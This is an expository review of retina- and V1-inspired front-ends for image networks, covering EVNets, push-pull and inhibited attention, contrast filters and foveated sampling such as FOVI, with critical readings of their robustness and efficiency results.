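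Two networks can be equally robust to adversarial attacks and still differ in how well they match human perception. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared an AlexNet with a VOneBlock (a simulated V1) to one that blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution. Both resisted attacks about equally well, and better than a standard AlexNet. The researchers then synthesised metamers for each network, which are images that produce nearly the same internal activity as a natural photograph. People recognised the objects in the blurring network's metamers much more often than in the VOneBlock network's.

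## Does adding retina-like processing or inhibition help further?

The VOneBlock reads pixel values directly, omitting the processing that happens between the photoreceptors and the cortex. In 2025, Piper and colleagues put a second fixed stage in front of it, the SubcorticalBlock, which imitates cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. They called the resulting networks Early Vision Networks, or EVNets. Other researchers have added just one mechanism from early vision to a network, such as inhibition between cells.

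### Inside the SubcorticalBlock

The block has four channels. Three imitate P cells and compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The fourth imitates M cells and does not distinguish colours. Each channel adapts to the overall light level, filters the image, normalises contrast and adds noise. Like the VOneBlock, the block models foveal cells at every position.

Light adaptation rescales each pixel value x by the mean x̄ of the whole image:

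x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

The result is the pixel's difference from the mean, divided by the mean. A pixel of 0.6 in an image with a mean of 0.4 becomes 0.5. If the light dims by half, the two values drop to 0.3 and 0.2, and the result is still 0.5. But haze adds light everywhere, which changes the result. Adding 0.2 to every pixel in the original image raises the two values to 0.8 and 0.6, and the result falls to 0.33.

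The filter has the centre-surround shape of a ganglion cell's receptive field. At a point (x, y) measured from the centre of the field, its weight is a difference of two bell curves (Gaussians):

w(x, y) = exp[−(x² + y²)/r_c²] − (k_s/k_c) · exp[−(x² + y²)/r_s²]

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k_s/k_c is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. In the model, the image is 7 degrees wide, which gives 32 pixels per degree. At that scale, the centre and surround radii are about 1.3 and 9 pixels for P cells, and about 2 and 20 pixels for M cells.

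Contrast normalisation then divides each filter response by a measure of the activity around it:

x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

The asterisk stands for a weighted sum of the squared responses nearby, with bell-shaped weights w_CN. The constant c₅₀ prevents division by very small numbers, and n sets the strength of the effect. If c₅₀ is 0.2 and n is 1, a response of 0.2 becomes 0.5 where the square root is also 0.2, and a response of 0.8 stays at 0.8 where the square root is also 0.8. This shrinks a fourfold difference in contrast to a factor of 1.6.

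Responses in the retina and thalamus vary less from trial to trial than responses in V1. Piper and colleagues therefore add some of the noise in the SubcorticalBlock and the rest in the VOneBlock, so that the variance of the V1 responses still roughly equals their mean.

To set the parameters, they presented drifting stripes to the model cells and measured six properties that physiologists had recorded in the primate thalamus, such as the radius of the centre and how strongly responses level off at high contrast. They then searched 640 settings to minimise the squared logarithm of the ratio between each model value and the average recorded one. The match is uneven. For the model's P cells, the centre radius is 0.041 degrees against a recorded 0.042, but the radius of the stimulus that excites them most is 0.094 degrees against 0.236. Several P-cell parameters also ended at the edge of the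 permitted range, so a better fit may lie outside it.

### Results on ImageNet

Piper and colleagues trained three networks of each kind with a ResNet50 back-end. Their robustness score is the mean of three accuracies: under 12 PGD attacks, on common corruptions, and on five test sets that change the image style. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
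| Clean accuracy | 75.4 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Robustness score | 26.8 | 34.5 | 36.1 |
| Attacks | 8.3 | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| Corruptions, all | 38.8 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Noise | 29.2 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
| Blur | 34.6 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Weather | 36.1 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Digital effects | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Changes of style | 33.4 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| Shape bias | 18.8 | 31.6 | 48.9 |

The VOneNet scores 7.7 points above the ResNet50, and the EVNet scores 9.3 points above it. The extra 1.6 points come with a 2.5-point drop in clean accuracy. The drop was larger with other back-ends, from 68.1% to 61.4% in EfficientNet-B0 and from 53.2% to 44.7% in CORnet-Z.

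The SubcorticalBlock failed most clearly on weather corruptions, where it deepened the loss already seen with the VOneBlock. The weather group here seems to contain only snow, frost and fog, because the published averages add up only if brightness counts as a digital effect. Piper and colleagues credit the block with invariance to luminance and contrast, yet fog mostly reduces contrast. The light-adaptation formula may partly explain the failure, since it cancels dimming but not haze.

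Under adversarial attack, the EVNet's advantage over the VOneNet is limited to a narrow range of perturbation sizes. At an L∞ limit of 1/1020, both networks have an accuracy of about 63%. At 1/255, the EVNet leads by 38.8% to 30.4%, but its accuracy falls to 3.0% at 4/255 and to zero at 16/255. An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3% over the full set of attacks, 3 points more than the EVNet, but did much worse on corruptions.

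Most of the improvement on changed styles comes from two test sets that algorithms generated from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 33.9% on ImageNet-Drawing and from 51.2% to 57.1% on ImageNet-Cartoon. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches collected from image searches, accuracy fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.7%.

A front-end is useful in practice only if it improves on good training alone. Piper and colleagues tested this with PRIME, a method that alters the training images with randomly drawn transformations. A ResNet50 trained with PRIME had a clean accuracy of 76.0% and a robustness score of 36.5, slightly higher than that of an EVNet trained without PRIME. Adding the EVNet front-end to the PRIME-trained model raised the score to 42.7, almost entirely because accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 30.7%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 52.6% to 53.2%. A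 VOneNet trained with PRIME reached 53.4% on corrupted images and was 2 points better than the EVNet on clean images, so with this training the SubcorticalBlock added little beyond a further 2 points of accuracy under attack.

### Does biological accuracy cause the gain?

Piper and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained the network. They tested these networks with only the two smallest perturbations under each norm, so the attack figures and robustness scores below are much higher than those in the previous table and not comparable with them.

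| Network | Clean | Attacks (reduced set) | Corruptions | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 16.4 | 39.1 | 29.5 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Full EVNet | 70.5 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| Without P cells | 60.7 | 46.7 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Without M cells | 70.3 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Without light adaptation | 69.8 | 55.1 | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| Without contrast normalisation | 70.7 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
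| Without subcortical noise | 72.6 | 48.5 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Without the VOneBlock | 71.6 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 44.3 |

The simulated V1 (the VOneBlock) is nearly dispensable when the network has a SubcorticalBlock. Without the VOneBlock, the network lost 2 points under attack but did better on clean and corrupted images. Compared with the ResNet50, the VOneBlock alone adds 13.2 points to the score, the SubcorticalBlock alone adds 14.8, and the two together add 15.1. The gains overlap almost completely, although the paper describes them as cumulative.

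*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) tested an earlier version of the design, with a retina-like block without noise, on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures. With a ResNet18 back-end, that block alone improved accuracy by a relative 12.7%, the VOneBlock alone by 10.3%, and both together by 18.1%. With VGG16, another standard network, the figures were 13.7%, 2.8% and 20.7%. The gains on corruptions therefore added up at least partly on these small images, but not on full-size ImageNet pictures.

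Noise in the SubcorticalBlock accounts for the EVNet's advantage under attack. When Piper and colleagues removed this noise, they increased the noise in the VOneBlock to keep the total variability of the V1 responses the same. Accuracy under attack still dropped by more than 5 points, to below that of the VOneNet. For the same total variability, noise added before the V1 filters therefore seems to protect the network better than noise added after them.

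The case for biological accuracy depends on whether making the model more like V1 also makes it more robust. One Brain-Score measure compares 22 of a model's response properties with those of real V1 cells. The VOneNet scores 0.754 on this measure and the EVNet 0.826. Much of the increase comes from surround suppression, in which a cell responds less when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field. Removing either the M cells or contrast normalisation undid most of the improvement (lowering the score to 0.763 and 0.768 respectively) but did not change robustness. On Brain-Score's other V1 measure, how well the model predicts the responses of individual cells, the EVNet did slightly worse than the VOneNet (0.364 against 0.375).

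These results fit a simple explanation, that most of the EVNet's extra robustness comes from small centre-surround filters with added noise. They count against the view that the EVNet is more robust because it resembles V1 more closely. The experiments don't show whether the thalamic recordings matter for those filters, because no variant kept the SubcorticalBlock but changed its parameter values. The VOneNet experiments did make this kind of comparison, replacing V1's distributions with uniform ones.

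Shape bias raises a similar difficulty, because less complete models of the retina came closer to people, who score 96%. Removing P cells from EVNet raised shape bias from 48.9% to 77.8%, and removing light adaptation raised it to 70.0%. The network without P cells receives only a coarse image without colour, which leaves it less texture to use. It did better than the full EVNet on sketches and stylised photographs, but it lost 10 points of accuracy on clean images and 7 on corrupted ones.

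### Inhibition by subtraction and division

Some V1 cells show push-pull inhibition, meaning that their preferred pattern excites them and its negative, with light and dark swapped, inhibits them. *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a layer that copies this with pairs of filters, a "push" filter for the pattern and a "pull" filter for its negative. Noise tends to excite both, so subtracting one response from the other cancels much of the noise. The layer made small networks considerably more robust to noise on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR sets of small photographs.

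*PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar unit in the first layer of ResNets. Unlike the VOneBlock's fixed filters, the push filter is learned, and the pull filter is its counterpart of opposite contrast. With PRIME, their ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error of 49.95 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured. Much of this reduction probably comes from PRIME, which alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 13.5 points in Piper and colleagues' experiments.

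The subtraction does nothing if the two filters are exact opposites of equal strength. When the push filter gives a response x, the pull filter gives −x. If each passes on only positive values, the difference is

max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x

This is the output of a single ordinary filter. Piper and colleagues use the identity to save computation by keeping one signed value instead of modelling separate cells for increases and decreases in light. A push-pull layer can differ from an ordinary filter only if the pull response differs from the push response in more than its sign, for example because the pull filter is larger or weaker.

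Inhibition can also work by division, as in the contrast normalisation of EVNets and the tuned normalisation described earlier. This divisive normalisation had little effect on robustness in either case. Removing it from the EVNet lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 0.2 points. Piper and colleagues also cite work in which normalisation made VOneNets more robust to corruptions and a closer match to V1. They suspect that EVNets need normalisation inside the V1 stage too, because surround suppression in these models is still weaker than in real cells. The evidence that normalisation makes models more like V1 is stronger than the evidence that it makes them much more robust.

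Vision transformers have no filters of this kind. To relate image patches to one another, they compute a score for each pair and convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. A patch with a very negative score still receives a small positive weight. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, compute a second set of weights with the signs of the scores reversed, called softmin, and subtract it:

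new weight = max(softmax − α · softmin, ε)

The constant ε is a tiny positive number, and training adjusts the strength α from a starting value of 1. A final step rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. For example, softmax gives four patches with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 weights of 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06. With α at 1, the new weights are 0.71, 0.29 and practically zero for the last two.

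The change made the networks' attention maps much more concentrated on the object. Among the most strongly attended parts of each image, the share that fell on the object rose by more than 25 percentage points. The effect on accuracy was far smaller:

| Test | Standard transformer | With inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean accuracy | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Points lost when a watermark is added | 10.0 | 9.3 |
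| Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest group | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| COCO object detection, mean average precision | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| COCO with replaced backgrounds | 37.5 | 38.6 |

The hardest group in Waterbirds is water birds pasted onto land backgrounds, so a gain of 2.2 points suggests somewhat less reliance on background. The standard detector loses 0.7 points when backgrounds are replaced, though van der Wal and colleagues call this loss substantial. The improvement on watermarked images is smaller than the variation between training runs. A competing method that subtracts two separately computed sets of attention weights did not improve on the standard transformer on ImageNet-R or watermarked images, so how the weights are subtracted seems to matter. The link to biology is loose, since the mechanism relates patches anywhere in the image and has no counterpart to a receptive field.

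### Contrast signals for night and bad weather

Neural networks have used centre-surround filters for some years, usually without other retina-like processing. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Babaiee and colleagues fed the filters' output to deeper layers as extra input, which improved robustness on NORB, a test set that varies pose and lighting. Hasani and colleagues applied difference-of-Gaussians filters to the output of a network's first layer.

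Stracke and colleagues use the filters to prepare images for street scenes at night. Their front-end has no trainable parameters. It first converts the colours to brightness alone, to opponent pairs such as red against green, or leaves them unchanged. It then blurs the image five times in succession with a 3 by 3 averaging filter and subtracts the mean of the five blurred versions from the original:

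z = y − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅) / 5

Here y is the image after the colour step, and y₁ to y₅ are the increasingly blurred versions. Evenly lit areas give values near zero, and edges give large positive or negative ones. An optional last step sets the smallest magnitudes to zero.

The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. The networks were trained on daytime scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and tested on scenes with night, fog, rain and snow from the ACDC dataset. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each category divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. The table gives this score in per cent over all ACDC conditions, using the best of the three colour versions for each network.

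| Network | Ordinary colour image | Best contrast version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 | +11.0 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 | +3.5 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 | −2.2 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 | +4.8 |
| InternImage | 72.0 | 68.4 | −3.6 |

The front-end improved the two weakest networks and Mask2Former but worsened InternImage, by far the best of the five. In fog, SegFormer fell from 63.7% to at best 57.8%, and InternImage from 84.1% to 81.4%, which contradicts Stracke and colleagues' own claim that contrast signals help across architectures in fog and snow. SegFormer also lost between 2 and 5 points on the daytime scenes.

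The method looks best at night, but a control experiment weakens the case for the retinal filter. On Dark Zurich, another set of night scenes, DeepLabv3+ scored 7.6% with ordinary images, 18.4% with contrast computed from brightness, and 20.8% with plain greyscale images and no contrast step. SegFormer's corresponding scores were 14.0%, 20.0% and 21.5%. Contrast filtering also helped when the colours were unchanged, raising the scores to 18.5% for DeepLabv3+ and 18.8% for SegFormer, so it has an effect of its own, but it gave these two networks no further gain at night once colour was removed.

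The contrast image does have an advantage for transmission and storage, because most of its values carry little information. When Stracke and colleagues set the smallest 70% of values to zero, the score of DeepLabv3+ with opponent colours fell only from 66.6% to 62.9% on daytime scenes. Doing the same to ordinary images cut the score from 66.7% to 16.1%. The brightness version lost about 12 points.

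### Electrical coupling between photoreceptors

Neighbouring photoreceptors are connected by gap junctions, channels that let electric current pass directly from one cell to the next. The current flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower, which smooths out random differences. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated one photoreceptor per pixel. The voltage V of cell i changes according to

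C · dV_i/dt = −g_L(V_i − E_L) + Σ g_gap(V_j − V_i) + I_i

C is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to its resting value E_L, the sum adds the currents from neighbouring cells j, and I_i is the current that the pixel's light produces. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds per image. Each cell's peak voltage becomes a pixel of the filtered image, which an ordinary network classifies.

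Three networks with the filter were 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6% accurate on greyscale CIFAR-10 images under a PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03 (close to 8/255). Networks protected by JPEG compression or by rounding pixel values fell to about 10%. After training with salt-and-pepper noise, the filtered networks reached 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%. The first and third are close to the accuracy of about 89% on clean images.

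These figures are less remarkable than they seem because Yue and colleagues calculated each perturbation on the classifier alone, then passed the altered image through the filter. The filter could therefore blur away perturbations that were never designed to survive it. Another warning sign is that the noise-trained ResNet50 did better under PGD (83.1%) than under a one-step attack with half the maximum change (75.7%), although PGD should be the stronger attack.

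The paper also rewrites the filter as a recurrent network of 600 time steps, through which gradients can pass. When the attack used those gradients, it succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. The paper argues that the version without gradients is biologically faithful because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. This lack of feedback is a reason not to train the filter, but an attacker can still compute the gradient of any filter whose equations are known.

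## How can a network sample an image as the retina does?

A foveated network samples the image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, so it has a periphery, unlike the VOneBlock and the SubcorticalBlock. Its designers must choose where to place the samples and how to run a network on samples that don't form an ordinary grid. Most of them want to save computation, and their experiments measure how much accuracy a network keeps when it receives fewer samples.

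### The magnification formula

Most designs start from the linear form of cortical magnification, in millimetres of V1 per degree of the visual field. Vision scientists usually describe it with

M(r) = k / (r + a)

where r is the eccentricity in degrees, k sets the overall scale, and a sets how quickly magnification falls. *Biases in Volumetric Versus Surface Analyses in Population Receptive Field Mapping* uses the same formula in other symbols and gives the meaning of a: it is the eccentricity at which magnification has dropped to half its central value. Without a, the formula would give infinite magnification at the centre of gaze. According to *Cortical distance unifies the extent of parafoveal contour interactions*, a typically lies between 0.6 and 1 degree.

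When a is 0.5, magnification falls 17-fold from the centre of gaze to 8 degrees, and 100-fold by about 50 degrees. The 100-fold fall fits the drop from fovea to periphery that *Unpacking the V1 map* gives for human V1. The formula ignores differences between directions, a simplification that *Modeling Magnification and Anisotropy in the Primate Foveal Confluence* accepts as a first approximation.

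In a foveated network, samples take the place of cortex. Where M is high, neighbouring samples lie close together.

### Log-polar images and warped grids

The oldest design places the samples on rings around the point of gaze. Every ring has the same number of samples, and the ring radius r grows by a constant factor from one ring to the next. Each sample has two coordinates, log r and the angle θ. Writing the rings as rows and the angles as columns gives a rectangular image that any ordinary network can process.

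Rotating or scaling the scene around the point of gaze shifts this log-polar image. Rotation adds a constant to every θ, and doubling the scene's size adds log 2 to every log r. *RetinotopicNet* (2020) shows an example in which a 30-degree rotation slides the log-polar image sideways and wraps it around at the edge. Convolutional networks tolerate shifts fairly well, so log-polar input should make them tolerate rotation and zoom.

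The drawback of log-polar sampling is that a filter's orientation in the scene depends on where it is applied. A filter that responds to lines along a column of the log-polar image detects lines that point at the centre of gaze in the scene. These lines are horizontal to the right of gaze and vertical above it. *Biologically Inspired Deep Learning Model for Efficient Foveal-Peripheral Vision* also attributes poor object recognition to the severe deformations and discontinuities of log-polar images.

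The shape of the filters changes too. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a pure log-polar grid leaves a hole at the centre of gaze. Using log(r + a) instead of log r closes the hole, but it makes the spacing between rings proportional to r + a, while the spacing between neighbours on a ring is proportional to r. The spacing along a ring, relative to the spacing between rings, is therefore proportional to r/(r + a). With a = 0.5 degrees, r/(r + a) is 0.17 at 0.1 degrees, 0.5 at 0.5 degrees and 0.94 at 8 degrees. A filter that is round in the log-polar image therefore covers a patch of the scene that becomes wider around the ring, relative to its depth, as eccentricity increases. The effect gets worse as a increases.

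Warped Cartesian grids avoid the change of coordinates and produce a square picture with an enlarged centre and squeezed edges, as through a fisheye lens. Filters keep their orientation along the horizontal and vertical lines through the point of gaze but tilt somewhat on the diagonals. Their shape is distorted in the opposite way from that of log-polar filters. If the warp moves a point from distance r to distance log((r + a)/a), again with a at 0.5, a filter that is round in the warped picture covers a patch of the original image that is longer along the line to the point of gaze than across that line, by a factor of 1.9 at 1.56 degrees and 3 at 8 degrees. Blauch and colleagues measured this kind of radial stretching in one published sensor.

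### Equal spacing in every direction

FOVI, the "foveated vision interface" of Blauch and colleagues, does not use a rectangular image, so that it can keep the samples evenly spaced in every direction at each point.

The first step places the rings. Adding up magnification from the centre of gaze outwards gives the distance w on a V1-like map:

w(r) = ∫₀ʳ ds/(s + a) = log(r + a) − log a

FOVI puts the rings at equal steps of w, which means equal steps in log(r + a). If the field has radius R and there are n rings, ring j has the radius

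r_j = a · [((R + a)/a)^(j/n) − 1]

The second step places the samples on each ring. If Δw is the step in w, the gap between rings near eccentricity r is about Δw · (r + a). To make the gap along the ring equal to this, the ring needs

N(r) = 2πr / (Δw · (r + a))

samples. The inner rings therefore hold fewer samples than the outer ones, whereas a log-polar grid puts the same number on all of them.

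Take a field of 8 degrees radius with a at 0.5. The total distance w is log(8.5/0.5) = log 17, or 2.83. Half of that distance corresponds to r = 0.5 × (√17 − 1) = 1.56 degrees, so half the rings lie within 1.56 degrees of gaze. With 50 rings, a ring at 0.1 degrees would hold about 18 samples, one at 1.56 degrees about 84 and the outermost about 104. The number of samples within eccentricity r is proportional to

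log((r + a)/a) − r/(r + a)

which is 0.66 at 1.56 degrees and 1.89 at 8 degrees. About 35% of the samples thus fall within 1.56 degrees of gaze, an area that makes up 3.8% of the field. A uniform grid would put 3.8% of its samples there.

Increasing the parameter *a* weakens the foveation, and at very large values the sampling becomes uniform. Blauch and colleagues can therefore compare foveated and uniform networks by changing only this parameter.

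The samples are equally dense everywhere on the V1-like map, but the map is a curved surface. The circumference of its rings, 2πr/(r + a), grows with r at first and then levels off, so the surface resembles the closed end of a test tube. Cutting the surface along the vertical line through the point of gaze and flattening the halves gives two maps much like those in the left and right V1.

Killick, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Foveation in the Era of Deep Learning*, had already built a sensor with nearly even local spacing. They based it on the arrangement of seeds in a sunflower head, where each new seed is rotated from the last by a fixed angle derived from the golden ratio. The sampling points are uniformly dense inside a chosen radius, and beyond it their distances from the centre grow exponentially. Blauch and colleagues object that this sensor has no matching map of the cortex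 and has more settings to tune.

### Convolution without a grid

A standard 3 by 3 filter needs neighbouring pixels in fixed positions, which an irregular set of samples does not provide. FOVI replaces the square window with each unit's k nearest neighbours (for example, 9), measured along the curved surface.

The network still learns one filter, called the reference kernel, on an ordinary square grid. FOVI measures each neighbour's distance from the unit along the surface and its direction from the unit in the visual field. It uses these two numbers to find a position on the reference kernel, then multiplies the neighbour's value by the weight there. Measuring distance along the surface makes filters cover larger patches of the scene farther from gaze, while measuring direction in the visual field lets a filter for vertical edges detect them everywhere. Doubling the reference kernel's resolution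 in each dimension raised accuracy on ImageNet by about 3%. The method is slower because scattered neighbours are harder to process efficiently than a regular window.

Killick and colleagues also use nearest neighbours, but they build each filter as a weighted sum of fixed patterns (derivatives of a bell curve) and train only the weights. Blauch and colleagues suspect that this restriction would hurt performance on larger datasets.

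| Sensor | What the network receives | Peripheral filter in the scene | Filter orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-polar, a above 0 | Rectangle of rings and angles | Increasingly stretched around the ring | Turns with direction from gaze |
| Warped Cartesian | Square picture with enlarged centre | Stretched towards the gaze | Roughly constant |
| Sunflower | Scattered points | Nearly round | Constant |
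| FOVI | Points on a curved surface | Nearly round | Constant |

In a five-layer convolutional network with this sensor, receptive fields grew in proportion to eccentricity, and grew faster in later layers, as they do in the human visual cortex. The growth with eccentricity disappeared when Blauch and colleagues made the sampling nearly uniform. This growth follows directly from the sensor's geometry, so the match with the cortex confirms that the design works as intended but isn't independent evidence for it.

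Vision transformers are easier to convert because only their first step depends on the grid. FOVI chooses a second, coarser set of points as patch centres and assigns each one its nearest samples. The patch filters of a transformer already trained on ordinary images can serve as reference kernels.

The rest of the network must still adapt to the unfamiliar input. Blauch and colleagues started from DINOv3, a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, and used low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 400 by 400 matrix at their chosen rank of 8, it trains 6,400 numbers instead of the 160,000 that full retraining would change. Adapting the patch step and the first half of the layers worked best on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. It beat full retraining by about 10%, because full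 retraining overfitted the smaller dataset.

### What foveation saves

Blauch and colleagues first trained convolutional networks that took about 4,096 samples from each 256-by-256-pixel image, or one sample for every 16 pixels. The networks saw four random fixations near the centre of each image in training and up to 20 in testing, and averaged their answers across fixations. Accuracy on ImageNet was highest at an intermediate level of foveation (*a* = 0.5) and lower with both stronger foveation and uniform sampling.

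Very strong foveation probably fails in part because it wastes samples. If a 256-pixel image spans 16 degrees, its pixels are 0.06 degrees apart. When a = 0.5, the innermost of 4,096 samples are only about 0.03 degrees apart, which is closer than the pixels. When Blauch and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels before sampling, the strongly foveated networks lost the most accuracy, as expected if samples were being wasted. However, they concluded that this did not explain the whole pattern.

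The next table gives their results for the DINOv3 transformers on ImageNet. Samples and GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image) are totals over all fixations.

| Network | Fixations | Samples | GFLOPs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 172.4 | 87.1 |
| Large, FOVI | 1 | 3,976 | 58.4 | 84.4 |
| Large, FOVI | 3 | 11,928 | 175.3 | 85.3 |
| Small, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 6.2 | 79.4 |
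| Small, FOVI | 1 | 3,976 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Small, uniform | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 69.3 |
| Small, log-polar | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
| Small, FOVI | 3 | 11,928 | 6.1 | 73.5 |
| Small, uniform | 3 | 12,288 | 6.1 | 72.6 |

The large network kept 84.4% accuracy with a thirteenth of the samples and a third of the computation. Blauch and colleagues did not test it on uniform images of the same low resolution, so how much foveation contributed is unknown. They did make that comparison with the small network, and foveation raised accuracy by 0.7 points with one fixation and 0.9 with three. The large network may therefore have kept most of its accuracy because strong pretrained networks handle small images well.

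Sensor geometry mattered more. Log-polar sampling scored 5.7 points below FOVI with the same number of samples. Blauch and colleagues suggest that its turning filters differ too much from those the network learned on ordinary images. Killick and colleagues found a similar ranking with networks trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet categories, so pretraining cannot fully explain the log-polar deficit. When the network could choose one fixation, accuracy was 74.2% with the sunflower sensor, 71.8% with several nested crops and 70.7% with a log-polar sensor. The objects in both studies were mostly upright, so a network that discards absolute orientation loses a useful cue.

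Both studies also found that mild foveation worked best. The transformers did best with a = 2.79, which makes the spacing at 8 degrees only about 4 times that at the centre. Killick and colleagues' standard networks did best when the uniform central zone took up 60% of the sensor's radius.

Even with extra fixations, foveated networks were less accurate than full-resolution networks that used similar computation. With three fixations, the large FOVI network used slightly more computation than the full-resolution network and was 1.8 points less accurate. Killick and colleagues' network reached 76.5% with three fixations and 0.61 GFLOPs, while an ordinary network reached 78.4% with 0.55 GFLOPs. At these image sizes, foveation is useful when there is too little compute to process the whole image at full resolution. Otherwise, a single full-resolution pass is better.

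The balance should shift toward FOVI with larger images, because the computation a transformer needs to relate patches to one another rises steeply with image size. Blauch and colleagues calculate that 20 fixations at their low resolution need about a hundredth of the computation of one pass over a 1,024-pixel image. They did not measure accuracy at that size, and they did not compare FOVI with other ways of reducing the number of patches.

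Robots must process every image quickly. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) describes a robot-vision transformer that covers its view with 20 patches, small at the point of gaze and larger around it, instead of the 324 needed for a fine uniform grid. This reduces the comparisons between patches from about 105,000 to 400. Standard pretrained weights don't work with the irregular layout, so the researchers pretrained their own networks. In *Seeing More with Less*, Gizdov, Ullman and Harari (2025) report that foveated sampling also improved question answering and object detection in models that combine images with language.

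These results all concern efficiency, meaning accuracy on ordinary images for a given number of samples or operations. They don't show whether foveated networks fail on different images than networks that sample uniformly do.

### How much depends on centred objects?

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so a sensor that samples the middle most densely will do well on such pictures whether or not foveation is a good strategy in general.

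In the clearest test, Killick and colleagues compared a foveated sensor with uniform sampling, using the same number of pixels for each. With a fixed central gaze, the foveated sensor reached 72.5% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories, against 70.0% for uniform sampling, a gain they attribute to centred objects. They then placed handwritten digits of varying size on a large blank canvas and limited each network to about 784 samples. When the digits were in the centre, the foveated network scored 98.3% and the uniform one 86.6%. When the digits were in random places, the foveated network fell to 79.2%, while the uniform one stayed at 86.9%. Letting the foveated network move its gaze raised its accuracy to 97.9%, so a network with a fovea needs some way to find the object.

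FOVI's gain is harder to explain this way, because its networks sampled each image around several random points, though all were near the middle. Blauch and colleagues ran two tests, with conflicting results. In the first, they showed the networks only a fifth of the image area around each fixation. Over 20 fixations, this helped the more uniform networks and made no difference to the foveated ones, as expected if foveation helps by concentrating on the subject. In the second, they let fixations fall farther from the centre, and accuracy rose, whereas it should have dropped if central content were the whole explanation.

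They also found that the more uniform networks fitted their training images more closely but did no better on new ones. Foveation may therefore help by leaving out background detail that a network would otherwise memorise. This would help even when objects are off-centre, provided the gaze lands on them. On present evidence, the centring of objects in images accounts for most of foveation's advantage with a single central fixation, and for an unknown part of FOVI's advantage with many fixations.

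### Log-polar input and rotated images

Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2024), in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the errors of networks trained on log-polar and ordinary images. Their log-polar images have 224 by 224 values, as many as an ordinary input, so they save no computation. They retrained one copy of a pretrained ResNet-101 on log-polar images and another on ordinary images with a circular mask. For each test image, they then searched for the rotation, reduction in size or shift that most increased the network's error.

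| Test | Original network | Retrained, ordinary images | Retrained, log-polar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.7 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| Worst rotation | 46.1 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Worst reduction in size | Near chance | Near chance | 51.0 |
| Worst shift | 55.9 | 52.0 | 8.0 |

This pattern arises because rotation and zoom around the point of gaze become shifts in a log-polar image, which the network tolerates, while moving the object away from the point of gaze deforms the whole log-polar image. All the networks still failed when the scene was greatly enlarged, and the log-polar network did slightly worse than the others.

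Log-polar sampling makes a network only partly tolerant to rotation. When Jérémie and colleagues rotated all images by the same angle, the log-polar network lost at most 2.9 points of accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost up to 15.8. But when they chose the worst angle for each image, the log-polar network's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 47.0%. Rotation therefore still changes the answer for many images, though about as many are misclassified at one angle as at another. Log-polar sampling turns a rotation into a shift, which convolutional networks tolerate only approximately.

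Fine-tuning on images cropped to the object raised worst-case accuracy under rotation to 55.4% for the log-polar network and lowered it to 37.4% for the ordinary one. On unaltered images, the same cropping helped the ordinary network more (4.0 points, against 3.1 for the log-polar network), so centring an object does not benefit only log-polar sampling.

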